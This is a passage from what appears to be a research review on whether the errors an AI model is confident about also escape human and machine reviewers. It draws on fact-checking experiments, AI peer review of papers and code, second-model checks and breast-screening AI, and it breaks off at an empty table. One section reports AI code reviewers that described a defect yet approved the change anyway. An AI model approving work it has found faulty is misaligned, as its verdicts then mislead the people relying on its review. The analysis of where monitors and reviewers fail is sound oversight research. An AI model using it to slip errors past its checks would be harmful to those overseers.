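The labels treated as correct in this experiment also came from people. Three raters specially trained in fact-checking judged each sentence, and the majority verdict became the label. Jain and colleagues checked some of these labels and found them very accurate. But if the trained raters shared a misconception with the AI, the AI's verdict on that sentence would count as correct, and the most worrying kind of shared miss would not appear in the data.

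Wrong labels can also make the AI's correct answers look like errors. If 2% of the labels were wrong, about 33 unflagged sentences would be mislabeled. The AI would probably be right about most of them, and each correct answer would be counted as a confident error, so this could account for about 30 of the 125 confident errors. A participant who agreed with the wrong label would seem to have caught the AI's mistake, which would make people and the AI look less alike than they are.

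The scoring of human verdicts has the opposite effect. A participant who answered "Can't confidently assess" counted as wrong, even though a reviewer who gave that answer wouldn't be approving the output. An AI error could be either a false sentence that the AI passed or a true sentence that it rejected. The published results don't separate the two, although only the first lets false information through.

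The participants weren't experts, and their individual accuracy on the whole set rose with practice, from 75.1% to 82.7% by the third round. Professional fact-checkers might catch many confident errors that the first group missed.

### When people see the AI's verdict

An operator can usually show a reviewer more than the output itself. Jain and colleagues tested nine ways of presenting the fact-checker's work, with about 72 people in each group. Some people saw only its search results, while others also saw quotations from the pages, its reasoning, its verdict or its confidence. One group saw two opposing arguments, as in a short debate.

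The table gives individual accuracy on the flagged sentences for three of the conditions. The starred figure is an estimate from the published averages.

| What people saw | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Search results, quotations, reasoning and verdict | 86% | about 45%* |

When people saw the AI's reasoning and verdict, they missed about 55% of its errors, up from 38.5% without help. They also did much better when the AI was right, so overall accuracy hardly changed. An operator who looked only at the average would think that showing the reasoning and verdict was harmless, even though reviewers had become considerably worse at catching the AI's errors, which was the job the system needed them to do.

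Search results and quotations were the only form of help that significantly raised overall accuracy. A later round combined this help with majority voting over more ratings per sentence, and people reached 84.5% accuracy on the flagged sentences. Overall accuracy rose to 91.3%, although some of these participants had practised in earlier rounds, which may explain part of the gain. About 167 errors remained. Because better help had reduced the errors on flagged sentences, the 125 unflagged errors were now the main source, making up three quarters of the total.

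Showing the AI's verdict and confidence without any reasoning also made people significantly worse at spotting its errors. The verdict alone had no significant effect, though that comparison doesn't establish that the confidence figure caused the harm. All of these sentences had a confidence of 62% or less, which the display would have labelled "low". People relied on the AI too much even with that warning, and "high (95%)" could well have a stronger effect. Strigini and colleagues worried about the same effect in X-ray reading.

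A bonus for accuracy helped people who worked alone, raising their accuracy on the AI's errors from 61.4% to 67.1%. But it didn't reduce over-reliance among people who saw the AI's reasoning and verdict. Over-reliance also persisted with practice. In the third round, people who saw everything, including the AI's confidence, scored 70.0% on the flagged sentences, compared with 74.1% for people without help. By then, even the search results and quotations no longer made a significant difference.

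The debate format avoided over-reliance, but people who saw it were no more accurate than people without help. They had about twice as much text to read as any other group, and some may have ignored it.

### Twenty minutes of research

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, tested whether people can overcome a misleading verdict if they have enough time to investigate. In the study, 106 British freelancers each answered 48 two-option questions on contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. Participants saw an answer and explanation from GPT-4 and knew that its answers were "correct most of the time, but not all of the time". They then spent about 20 minutes researching each question online, without using other AI systems.

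GPT-4's answers were right 75% of the time. After doing research, participants who saw only its answer and explanation were right 74% of the time, and those who also received a list of research questions from GPT-4 were right 73%. Neither group did better than it would have by accepting every answer. On average, participants in the first group rejected about as many correct answers as wrong ones.

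Doing research also made people more confident in GPT-4's answers, including the wrong ones. A long explanation contains many claims, and most of them may be true even when the conclusion is false. Recchia and colleagues suggest that people grew more confident in the conclusion whenever they found support for any of these claims. In the second wave, participants could earn an extra $15 for each correct answer, but the pattern remained.

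Ten other people researched the same questions without an AI answer and were right 73% of the time. Two scored 89.6% and 87.5%, higher than any of the 106 participants who had seen GPT-4's answers. Two others scored 50% and 58.3%. Ten people are too few to show that seeing the AI's answer held good researchers back, but the spread in their scores suggests that choosing reviewers carefully could matter more than giving every reviewer a little more help.

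The direction of the bias is a problem for anyone who audits confident outputs, because reviewers who know that the system is usually right in such cases may search for confirmation. With a low-confidence output, they at least have a reason to be suspicious. An audit would measure reviewers' ability to catch errors more fairly if it mixed confident and unconfident outputs and hid the scores.

### Catching errors through contradictions

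An earlier experiment by Recchia and colleagues gives a more specific reason to expect people to miss the same errors that a model's confidence signals miss. In it, 192 people each discussed four difficult questions with GPT-3.5, which had initially answered exactly three of the four correctly. People were right 55% of the time before the conversations and 71% afterwards, but they would have been right 75% of the time if they had accepted GPT-3.5's initial answers.

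Each participant had one question that GPT-3.5 had got wrong, so there were 192 chances to catch an error. People ended up with the right answer in 72 of them, or 37.5%. Recchia and colleagues read those 72 conversations to find out how:

- In 20 cases, GPT-3.5 gave the correct answer during the conversation, despite its earlier mistake.
- In 40 cases, the person drew contradictory statements out of it, worked out the answer by combining its replies to different questions, or did both.
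- The remaining 12 included accidental answers, lucky guesses and one person who already knew the answer.

Many of the successes therefore depended on GPT-3.5 being inconsistent. Checking for agreement across samples also depends on inconsistency, so it can't flag errors that the model repeats consistently. If the model also defends such an error coherently, a reviewer who looks for contradictions won't find any and will miss the error too.

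The mechanism applies to people who learn about a question mainly by talking to the model. A reviewer with independent knowledge doesn't need the model to contradict itself to notice an error. Recchia and colleagues found signs of this when they reanalysed an older experiment in which people using a chatbot had outperformed both the chatbot alone and people alone. On factual questions, people did worse when they had longer conversations. Much of their success could have come from giving their own answer when they knew it and accepting the chatbot's when they didn't.

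Checking outputs against the reviewer's own knowledge catches errors about things the reviewer knows and the model doesn't. It misses every error about things neither knows, and it becomes less useful as models learn more. Its effect on the overlap between the errors that reviewers miss and those that confidence signals miss depends on whether the model is confident about the things the reviewer doesn't know. A specialist may know the rare fact that a model gets wrong with full confidence, but a general reader usually won't.

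Showing participants arguments for both answers before they talked to GPT-3.5 made them more likely to be right when its initial answer was wrong, but didn't significantly improve their overall accuracy. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) caution in *Confirmation Bias*, the published version, that their disappointing results apply to these simple forms of help and provide little evidence about more elaborate methods of oversight.

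### Errors that people would make themselves

People may find an error especially convincing if they would have made it themselves. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) tested people on questions that fewer than half of the participants in a pilot study had answered correctly. When a language model gave an answer without explanation or sources, people agreed with 78.2% of its wrong answers but only 67.2% of its correct ones. They were also more confident about the wrong answers and spent less time on them.

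The choice of questions largely explains this result, as the researchers acknowledge. If most people hold a misconception, a wrong answer that matches it will seem right to them and the correct answer will seem suspicious. The result is therefore a poor estimate of how often people approve wrong answers in general. But it supports one step in the argument for shared misses, because it connects the errors people make with the errors they approve. The students in Liu and colleagues' data often chose the same wrong answers as models, and this experiment suggests that such students would also have trouble rejecting those answers from a model.

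Whether an explanation helps may depend on who is checking. In a small test with 19 people and 40 items, *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) reports that people judged answers correctly 83.6% of the time when they saw only the answer and 80.9% when they also saw a justification. The average accuracy of three small language models rose from 55% to 85% when they saw the justifications. The difference for people is too small to mean much with so few participants. Still, the contrast is a reason not to use AI judges to predict how an explanation will affect human reviewers.

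### Hard questions and easy checks

An older and much larger study, *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, *Nature*, 2024), looked for any level of difficulty at which an operator could rely on either the model or the person checking its output. The researchers tested models from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families on five tasks: adding numbers, solving anagrams, naming large cities near a given place, answering science questions and transforming information. They first asked people how hard the problems seemed, then had mostly non-expert participants judge the models' outputs as correct, incorrect or evasive, or say they were unsure.

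A safe region is a range of difficulty in which the model rarely makes errors and people notice the few it makes. The researchers found one only for easy additions and for a wider range of anagrams. Models made more errors as problems became harder, but people didn't reject answers correspondingly more often. They could tell that a problem was hard and still approve a wrong answer to it.

The answers in both exceptions are easy to check. An anagram may take a long time to solve, but anyone can see whether a proposed word uses the right letters. To check the largest city within 300 kilometres of a given town, a person needs a map and population figures. Universitat Politècnica de València's press release, *Large artificial intelligence language models, increasingly unreliable*, concludes that user supervision isn't the solution, but the anagram result suggests that supervision can work when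 checking an answer takes much less effort than solving the problem.

Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues recorded whether a model declined to answer or avoided the question, but they didn't measure its confidence. An operator could use these responses as a crude trigger and send only those cases to a person. Every wrong answer that participants approved would then have escaped both the trigger and human review. But the results can't show whether errors that escape the trigger also tend to escape reviewers, because when a model declines or avoids a question, there is no wrong answer for a reviewer to catch or miss.

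The newest models in the main study date from 2023, so its model error rates are out of date. Soon after publication, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues collected dozens of examples of similar failures from newer models, including o1-preview and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. These were anecdotes about the models' answers and didn't test whether people would notice the mistakes.

More recent evidence from a legal task suggests that difficulty predicts some errors and not others. *Are LLM Assistants Regulatory Ready?* (2026) tested seven systems on questions about the EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence. Wrong answers were more common on questions that a human annotator judged harder, but errors in the supporting references were essentially unrelated to difficulty. A reviewer who checked carefully only on hard questions would therefore miss bad references on easy ones. Missing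 them is especially risky because *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) finds that citations and fluent writing can hide factual errors from human evaluators.

### Experts and planted errors

Experts may miss an AI's mistakes even when they have already formed their own opinion. In *EduPanel*, Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) built an AI judge that scores teaching videos from 1 to 5 on qualities such as factual accuracy, pacing and use of examples. Twelve people with university degrees and teaching experience first scored 12 videos on their own. They then saw the AI's scores and reasons, said how far they agreed with each, and could revise their own scores.

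The researchers had changed some of the AI's scores by at least two points. They analyzed 26 of these planted errors, after excluding cases that the experts couldn't have settled from the video or on which expert opinion was unclear. The experts knew that the AI could be wrong, but not that anyone had altered its scores.

Experts caught 44% of the planted errors and wrongly objected to 10% of the AI's sound scores. They caught 29% of the errors when the score was off by two points, 41% when it was off by three, and 55% when it was off by four, the full range of the scale. They caught undeserved praise (51%) somewhat more often than undeserved criticism (40%).

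A miss in this experiment was milder than approving a false statement, because it included neutral ratings of the score, and experts who failed to object seldom adopted the wrong score. They revised their own scores in only 21% of the 312 cases, and about 17% of those revisions (about 11 cases) moved towards the planted error. The experts also disagreed with one another considerably when they scored the videos alone, so a score two points from their own may not have looked like a clear mistake.

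Still, a catch rate of 44% is well below the 64% needed to make reviewing a wrong output worthwhile at the costs in Bachar and colleagues' content-moderation example, though real costs differ between tasks.

Planted errors can't show whether experts miss the same errors that a confidence signal misses. The researchers replaced the AI judge's original score, so the judge's confidence had nothing to do with the planted score. The same limitation applies to errors that researchers insert into scientific papers. Wen and colleagues avoided it by using mistakes that models had made, but they didn't record the models' confidence.

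The teaching videos also contained a real error that all 12 experts missed. A biology video placed DNA replication in prophase I, a stage of the cell division called meiosis, but replication happens earlier. The AI judge flagged the mistake, while the experts accepted the explanation as essentially correct, and one admitted to lacking the knowledge to judge it. Dong and colleagues found up to 16 cases in which the AI may have noticed something the experts overlooked, though some may be differences of opinion. At least in the biology case, an AI with different gaps in its knowledge caught an error that more reviewers from the same group would have missed.

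### How many errors a proper test would need

With about 111 flagged errors and 125 unflagged ones, Jain and colleagues have enough data for a rough test of whether people also tend to miss the errors that go unflagged. If people missed 38.5% of the flagged errors, the observed rate for unflagged errors would have to differ by about 13 percentage points to be statistically significant. The true difference would have to be about 18 points for a study of this size to detect it reliably. Reliably distinguishing 38.5% from 45% would take roughly 900 errors in each group.

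Some of the material for a larger test already exists in *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026), a collection of long solutions to problems in medicine, mathematics, science, programming, law and Lojban, in which experts marked or described the errors. For model-written solutions in law, surgery and Lojban, experts judged individual sentences, about 4,000 of which are usable. Researchers could show these solutions to other reviewers and check whether the reviewers identify the mistake, not just whether they reject the solution.

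Researchers would still need a confidence score from the model that wrote each solution. Experts wrote some of the flawed science solutions, and models wrote others when researchers asked them to introduce mistakes. Those solutions are useful for testing reviewers, but no model offered them as its best answer, which is also the drawback of the altered scores for teaching videos. A new test would have to start with ordinary model outputs, and the experts who establish the errors shouldn't see the confidence signal or the reviewers' verdicts.

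## What human and machine reviewers each find

Several research teams have given the same work to people and to AI systems and compared the faults each reported. The reports usually aren't much alike, though they should be if people and models shared most of their blind spots. This is the strongest evidence against the coincidence claim, but it is only about reviewers. Most of these comparisons use papers and code that people wrote, so the researchers had no model output whose confidence they could record.

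### Criticisms of scientific papers

Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, compared human and AI reviews of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. The human reviews were the official first-round reports, at most three per paper. The AI reviewers were GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro. They could read the manuscript, the supplementary files and any code, and could make up to five criticisms each. The researchers split every review into single criticisms, and 45 scientists spent 469 hours rating all 2,960 for correctness, significance and evidence.

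Two criticisms overlapped if they concerned the same part of the paper and made the same complaint about it. If one reviewer says that a figure lacks error bars and another dislikes its colours, their criticisms concern the same part but do not overlap. GPT-5.4 compared the criticisms and judged overlap correctly for 92.7% of a human-labelled sample. The researchers then corrected the totals for its error rate. The table shows how much of one human reviewer's report the other reviewers covered.

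| Compared with | Same part of the paper | Same criticism |
|---|---|---|
| Another human | 43.8% | 25.8% |
| One AI reviewer | 64.2% | 27.1% |
| Three AI reviewers together | 83.0% | 46.3% |

Three AI reviewers together commented on most of the parts of a paper that concerned a human reviewer, but made fewer than half of the humans' criticisms. Of the AI criticisms, 26% matched nothing in any human review, and the scientists judged 82% of those correct. Some of these criticisms came from reading the authors' code, which one scientist admitted to rarely doing because it takes so long. The most common weakness of the AI reviews was treating normal practice in the field as a flaw.

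However, a second human covered only 25.8% of the first one's criticisms, so by this measure models differ from people no more than people differ from each other. The AI reviews also made about half as many criticisms as the human ones (4.2 on average, against 8.8), so covering the same share suggests, if anything, a closer match. Much of the low overlap may mean that each reviewer notices only a small sample of what is wrong with a paper. If so, adding another reviewer should find more problems, but the low overlap doesn't show that people are especially good at seeing what models miss.

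*Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (Nguyen, Hao and colleagues, 2026) compared where human reviewers and AI systems commented, but not whether they made the same complaint. For 70 papers submitted to machine-learning conferences, it compared the official human reviews with the combined comments of three AI review systems. It measured overlap by Jaccard similarity, the number of paragraphs both sides commented on divided by the number at least one side commented on. On average, both commented on 7.16 paragraphs per paper, only the humans on 9.03 and only the AI systems on 14.67, which gives a similarity of 0.230.

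Whether 0.230 is low depends on how long the papers are. In a paper of 60 paragraphs, two reviewers who picked 16 and 22 of them at random would score about 0.18. The figure is therefore compatible with people and AI systems choosing paragraphs almost independently, and doesn't imply that they focus on different ones. Their comments differed more clearly in content. People wrote 39% of all the comments but 80% of those about the paper as a whole, such as its novelty, while the AI systems wrote a disproportionate share of the comments about experiments and derivations.

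A similar division appears in reviews of student work. *Jagged AI in Scientific Peer Review* (Lee, Szegda and colleagues, 2026) compared human and AI reviews of 72 data-analysis projects from a graduate statistics course. About five fellow students had reviewed each project, and the instructor had checked and combined their reviews. Four Claude Sonnet 4.6 agents with different instructions then raised up to 15 points per project. Other agents matched these points to the human ones, and the researchers judged 75% of the matches clearly right and 7% wrong.

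On average, each agent raised between 32% and 36% of the issues in the human reviews. All four missed the same 271 of these issues, more than half of which concerned what a result meant or whether the argument was coherent. The agents found faults that are hard to see without reading the code, such as a benchmark the students had calculated from simulated instead of real data. Giving an agent a checklist changed which technical faults it emphasised, but had no clear effect on how many of the human reviewers' issues it found. Chance alone would not produce such a consistent split, so this is better evidence than the paragraph counts that people and models tend to find different kinds of issues.

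### Errors planted in papers

Comparing reviews doesn't provide a list of known errors to check them against, so Nguyen and colleagues also inserted errors into papers from eight fields, including econometrics and genomics. An error counted as caught if a comment quoted the altered passage and an AI judge found that it explained the inserted error. On the 24 papers that every model reviewed, the best system caught 71.6% of the errors, and six models together caught 83.3%. The best system caught 85% of the flaws in experimental design or analysis, but only 47% of the small changes to formulas and numbers.

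Language models wrote and filtered these errors, which may have made them easier for other language models to notice. The researchers checked 40 by hand, judged 33 to be valid errors, and were unsure about five.

Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers by altering or deleting sentences. The best system, GPT-5.5 with high reasoning effort, caught 71, and the worst caught 30. Together, the systems caught 93, and the seven they all missed were omissions. For example, Litvak deleted one paper's statements about preregistration and about reporting every measure, which left open the possibility that the authors had reported only selected results. No system flagged this. Litvak didn't verify every planted error by hand, and an AI judge matched the systems' comments to the errors, so a few of the counts may be off.

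Neither team had people look for the planted errors. Litvak expects a careful reviewer to ask about unreported measures, but a hurried one might not, because nothing left on the page looks wrong. The missing definitions in Wu and Xiao's contracts are hard to notice for the same reason. A reviewer who knows what a document should contain has an advantage over one who judges only the text, and some evidence from software suggests that people who know a project do notice gaps.

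### Bugs and instructions in software

In *PROBE*, Paina, Müller and colleagues (2026) compared the bugs that AI coding agents report with the bugs that a software project's maintainers choose to fix. They collected 2,457 bugs that were present in 20 open-source projects on 1 January 2025 and that maintainers fixed over the next 18 months. Agents running ten different models then searched the 1 January versions for bugs. A reported bug counted as a match for a fixed bug if an AI judge decided that repairing one would also repair the other. In a test against expert labels, the judge found nearly all the true matches and made almost no false ones.

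The best agent found only 20.8% of the bugs that maintainers had fixed. But a panel of AI judges confirmed that 84% of the agents' findings that matched no fix were real, and a human grader who checked a sample agreed with 93% of the panel's firm verdicts.

The agents agreed with one another much more than with the maintainers. For each type of bug, Paina and colleagues compared the share of one run's findings that a second run of the same model also reported with the share of the maintainers' fixes that the second run reported. For GPT-5.6 Luna, the first share was a median of 6.3 times the second across 28 types of bug, and never less than 2.9 times. Some agreement between runs of one model is expected, but other models also tended to find and miss the same bugs as Luna. When all nine Luna runs in one analysis found a bug that maintainers had fixed, other models found it 87% of the time.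 When none of the nine did, other models found it 5% of the time.

The kinds of bug differed too. Wrong calculations and comparisons made up 18.5% of the agents' findings but 9.9% of the maintainers' fixes. Failures to handle a type of input the software was supposed to accept made up 7.7% of the findings and 18.0% of the fixes.

Maintainers' fixes are a poor record of what people notice, though. A maintainer may know about a bug for years and never consider it worth fixing. Maintainers also learn about bugs from users who run into them, whereas the agents mainly read the code. The study therefore shows that agents miss many bugs that matter to people, but it is weak evidence of which bugs a maintainer would miss when checking code.

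Yang, He and Zhou (2026), in *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch*, found even less overlap in a different kind of file, the written instructions that many software projects now contain for coding agents. These instructions cover matters such as which commands to run and which folders to leave alone. They collected 1,912 concerns that people had raised about proposed changes to these files, and gave the same changes to three AI reviewers with access to the whole project. Two human judges counted a concern as found only if they could quote a passage in the AI review that raised the same concern and pointed in the same direction.

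Codex found 1.3% of the concerns, Claude Code 3.2% and OpenCode 3.9%. Together they found 6.9%. In one case, a human reviewer objected to a file's reference to an old folder that had never existed, while OpenCode praised the file for avoiding that folder.

These files are an extreme case. About a third of the human concerns were that something was missing, and many others were that a rule was pointless or shouldn't exist, a judgment that depends on what the project's members want. The AI reviewers also got no credit for valid concerns that people hadn't raised, and a third of Codex's reviews were too short to address the instructions. Yang and colleagues cite an earlier test on ordinary code, in which single AI tools found 20% to 32% of the issues and four tools together found 41.5%.

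Still, the concerns about missing content fit Litvak's results. In real reviews of these files, 24.6% of human comments were about a missing rule, command or example, compared with only 5.4% of AI comments. People who knew the project could tell what the file lacked, while the AI reviewers commented more often on formatting and broken references.

### Describing a defect and approving it anyway

Most of these studies count comments, but confidence-triggered review depends on a verdict. Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) show in *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* that the two can differ widely. Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 each reviewed the same 90 code changes at three levels of effort. AI agents had written the changes for Django, a widely used web framework. All 90 had passed a benchmark's ordinary tests, but 55 were wrong by a stricter standard.

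The reviewers accepted between 45% and 78% of the wrong changes, depending on the model and the effort, for a total of 290 acceptances. In 111 of these, the review described the defect that made the change wrong, and in another 64 it described part of the defect. Scoring reviewers by their comments would credit them with finding these defects, even though they accepted the changes.

Some of these acceptances may have been reasonable. For 32 of the 55 wrong changes, the original request may not have required the behaviour that the stricter test checked, so a reviewer could notice the problem and rightly decide it was outside the task. Language models labelled which reviews described the defect, and no person checked the labels. But if the pattern holds, an operator could catch some missed errors with little effort by sending a person any change that the AI reviewer approved despite describing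 a fault in it.

### Estimating the faults that nobody reports

Unless the work contains planted errors, comparing a person's review with a model's can't reveal the faults that both missed. These are the most worrying faults, but they appear in neither report, so they can't be counted as overlap. Two reviewers can therefore seem to complement each other well while both missing the same serious mistake.

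Capture-recapture is a way to estimate how many faults went unseen. Ecologists use it to count animals, by marking the ones they catch, releasing them and seeing how many marked animals turn up in a second catch. For two reviewers, the estimate is

total faults = (number A found × number B found) / number both found

Suppose A finds 60 faults, B finds 50, and 30 of these are found by both. B has found half of A's faults. If B also finds half of all the faults, the total is 100, and the formula gives the same answer, 60 × 50 / 30 = 100. Together, A and B found 80 different faults, so about 20 remain unseen.

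The estimate assumes that B is no more likely to find a fault that A found than one that A missed. If there were also 50 faults that neither reviewer could notice, perhaps because both share a misconception, A would still find 60, B would still find 50, and both would still find the same 30. The formula would still give 100, but the true total would be 150, with 70 faults unseen instead of 20.

The same thing happens in a milder form whenever the reviewers' misses are positively correlated. If A finds a share *p* of the faults and B finds a share *q*, both find a share *pq* + *c*, where *c* is the covariance in Littlewood and Miller's formula. (It has the same value for finding faults as for missing them.) The estimate is then

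true total × *pq* / (*pq* + *c*)

The estimate is too low when *c* is positive and too high when it is negative. In the example with 150 faults, *p* is 0.40, *q* is 0.33 and *c* is about 0.067, so the estimate is two thirds of the true total. This is a problem for anyone using the method to look for shared misses, because it underestimates most when reviewers tend to miss the same faults.

Shen and colleagues' results show how large the error can be. Opus at medium effort rejected 29 of the 55 wrong changes and Haiku at high effort rejected 27, with 22 rejected by both. From those numbers alone, an operator would estimate that there were about 36 wrong changes in total. Since the two models rejected 34 between them, they would seem to have missed only about two. They missed 21, although some of those may be changes that only the stricter tests count as wrong.

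Litvak's 100 planted errors show a similar excess. Seven escaped all nine models, counting each model once at its best setting. If the models' misses had been unrelated, about one error in a thousand would have escaped all nine, so most likely none of the 100 would have.

*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) points out that other ways of estimating errors without an answer key usually assume models' errors are unrelated once the right answer is fixed, so they also fail when models share errors. Looking for contradictions doesn't require that assumption, but it misses self-consistent errors.

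Low overlap makes another reviewer valuable, but it also suggests that even three reviewers miss a good deal. If two human reviewers of a *Nature*-family paper each make about nine criticisms and share only a quarter of them, the formula suggests more than 30 possible criticisms per paper, many of which nobody makes. Some of these would be wrong or trivial.

### Reviewing other people's work

These studies provide little evidence about which errors a model's confidence signal would miss in the model's own output. When reviewing a paper, a model might point out that the number of participants who dropped out is missing, then omit the same number from a paper it writes, with no drop in its confidence signal. A review request directs the model to look for faults, whereas token probability and agreement across samples measure only how likely the model is to produce a given output.

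A model may also find its own errors more convincing than other people's, such as a slip in copying a table. Kadavath and colleagues' results with answers from smaller models suggested this. A good catch rate on human papers may therefore overstate how well a model can check its own work.

The comparison is still somewhat encouraging for human review. The faults left in a submitted paper are ones its authors missed, and the AI reviewer sees them fresh, as a human reviewer does when a model produced the work. That human reviewer might also catch the kinds of faults that people found and models missed in papers, such as a gap in the content or a conclusion that doesn't follow. But a fresh view doesn't guarantee this, since people missed between about a third and more than half of the errors in several of the experiments with AI outputs.

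Shen and colleagues came closer to a direct test because AI agents wrote the Django changes, but the researchers did not record the agents' confidence or any human reviews.

### A second model as the check

Human reviewers are expensive, so an operator may want a second model to check the outputs on which the first is confident. This works less well the more often the two models make the same errors.

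AI reviewers repeat one another more than people do. Kim and colleagues paired each criticism in one review with each criticism in another. The two criticisms overlapped in 20.9% of pairings between two AIs, 3.4% between two people, and 5.1% between a person and an AI. Part of the sixfold gap between AIs and people comes from the length of the reviews. Two identical reviews match on 4 of 16 pairings (25%) if each makes four points, but on only 9 of 81 (11%) if each makes nine. Adjusting for length leaves a gap of roughly three to one.

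Models also choose the same wrong answers. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models got a legal question wrong, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, but voting didn't reliably select that answer. Tan and colleagues found much less overlap, 9.6%, for self-consistent errors on factual questions.

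Choosing a model from another company helps avoid shared errors, but perhaps less as models improve. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models' errors were more strongly correlated when the models shared a developer or a base architecture, and also when they were individually more accurate.

Two studies of Jev, the model that reports a confidence score with each answer, come closest to testing whether a second model catches confident errors. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), three other language models applied the same scoring rules to cases that Jev had confidently got wrong. They gave Jev's wrong answer in 242 of 252 verdicts (96%), whereas about 50% would be expected if their errors were unrelated to Jev's.

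Li, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *JEV-as-a-Judge*, tested a version of confidence-triggered review in which GPT-6 replaces the expert. Jev judged 4,850 items, either choosing the better of two answers or checking an answer against evidence. It made 96 errors when its confidence was below 0.6, and GPT-6 got 63 of those items right. Jev had full confidence on 2,332 items and got 97.8% of them right, so it made about 51 errors. GPT-6 and Jev were both right or both wrong on all but two of these items, so GPT-6 could have corrected at most two of the 51 errors.

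As the reviewer, GPT-6 missed about 34% of Jev's least confident errors and at least 96% of the most confident ones. We would expect this pattern if errors that escape a model's confidence signals also escape reviewers, but wrong labels could produce much of it by marking both models wrong for the same correct answer. When a member of the team checked 26 fact-checking items that both models had supposedly missed, the evidence didn't support the label on 24 of them. Someone would have to check the confident errors by hand to find out how strong the pattern is among real errors.

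Either way, a second model's agreement adds little assurance when the first model is certain of its output. It is more useful when the first model is unsure, and Li and colleagues' system saved money by using GPT-6 mainly in those cases. The system sent GPT-6 31% of held-out comparisons between two answers, and was 0.9 percentage points more accurate than GPT-6 alone at 41% of the cost.

Pooling every model's findings catches more errors than taking a vote, as the planted errors show, but someone then has to sort through all the comments. The 11 system configurations that Litvak lists produced about 3,600 comments on ten papers, counting duplicates, and Litvak didn't measure how many were false alarms. Using a pool like that to check confident outputs would take up the expert time that the confidence trigger was supposed to save.

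## Breast cancer screening, where the truth arrives later

Breast screening programmes X-ray women who have no symptoms, typically every two years. In most European countries, two radiologists read each woman's mammograms, and the programme recalls women with suspicious findings for further tests. If the radiologists miss a cancer, it may cause symptoms before the next screening. A cancer diagnosed in that gap, after a normal reading, is called an interval cancer. Cancer registries record these cases, so researchers can later count many of the cancers that both radiologists missed.

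Several programmes also use AI systems that score each examination for signs of cancer. A low score amounts to a confident verdict of "normal", so a cancer with a low score is an unflagged error. If the radiologists also read the images as normal, the cancer is a shared miss. Researchers can run an AI system on old images that two radiologists have already read, so they have a human verdict on every examination, whatever its score. Hardly any tests of language models have confidence scores, human verdicts and later evidence of the right answer for the same cases.

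Follow-up doesn't identify every missed cancer, though. A slow-growing cancer that everyone missed may be found only at the next screening, where it counts as a successful detection. *Artificial intelligence in BreastScreen Norway* reports that among women who had earlier images and whose cancer radiologists found at a screening, 42% had received the AI's highest score at the previous round.

### A trial in which the score set the amount of reading

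The MASAI trial in Sweden randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard double reading or AI-supported screening. In the AI-supported group, one radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9 (low or intermediate risk), and two read those scored 10 (high risk), according to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues reported the interval cancers in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (*The Lancet*, January 2026). The detection rates in the table come from *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a 2026 review.

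| | AI-supported | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (share of these cancers found at screening) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of women without cancer correctly cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that AI support reduced radiologists' reading by 44%, with 82 interval cancers in the AI group and 93 in the control group. The difference in cancers could easily be chance. The data are compatible with anything from a 35% fall in the rate to an 18% rise, just under the trial's preset limit of a 20% rise. The trial therefore shows that radiologists could do much less reading without letting many more cancers through, but it does not show that AI support reduced the number that got through.

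The gain in sensitivity overstates the fall in misses. AI-supported screening found about 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, while interval cancers fell by only 0.2 per 1,000. Many of the extra cancers might otherwise have been found at a later screening or never have caused symptoms.

MASAI doesn't isolate the effect of the trigger, because the AI also marked suspicious areas on the images. A single radiologist who could see those marks may have done as well as two who couldn't. At least one radiologist also read every examination, whereas in confidence-triggered review no one checks the unflagged outputs.

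A German study used a system closer to confidence-triggered review. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) followed 461,818 women. The AI labelled 57% of the examinations normal and 1.5% highly suspicious, and left the rest unlabelled because its confidence was low. Radiologists still read every examination, but if they called one normal that the AI had labelled highly suspicious, an alert prompted them to look again.

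Among the 260,739 women whose images at least one radiologist read with the AI software, these alerts led to 204 cancer diagnoses. Radiologists found 20 cancers in the examinations that the AI had tagged as normal. The detection rate was 17.6% higher with AI than without it, and Eisemann and colleagues estimate that it would still have been 16.7% higher if nobody had read the examinations tagged as normal. The interval cancers were not yet known, so these figures cover only errors that either the AI or the radiologists caught.

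The "normal" tag may also have made radiologists less careful, as Strigini and colleagues feared. Radiologists spent a median of 16 seconds on tagged examinations and 30 seconds on those the software left unclassified. They found 0.13 cancers per 1,000 tagged examinations in the AI group and 0.23 per 1,000 in the control group, where the software hid the tag. But these rates are based on only 20 and 25 cancers, and the radiologists chose which examinations to read with the software. They also recalled slightly more women from tagged examinations in the AI group than in the control group, which doesn't suggest carelessness.

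### A million examinations sorted by score

The best evidence on overlap comes from *Retrospective evaluation of a CE-marked AI system*, in which Hovda, Larsen and colleagues (2025) ran a commercial AI system on Norwegian images from 2004 to 2021. Two radiologists had read each examination independently, without AI. They had caught 5,977 cancers, and another 1,812 later appeared as interval cancers.

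| AI score | Radiologists caught it | Interval cancer | Share that radiologists missed |
|---|---|---|---|
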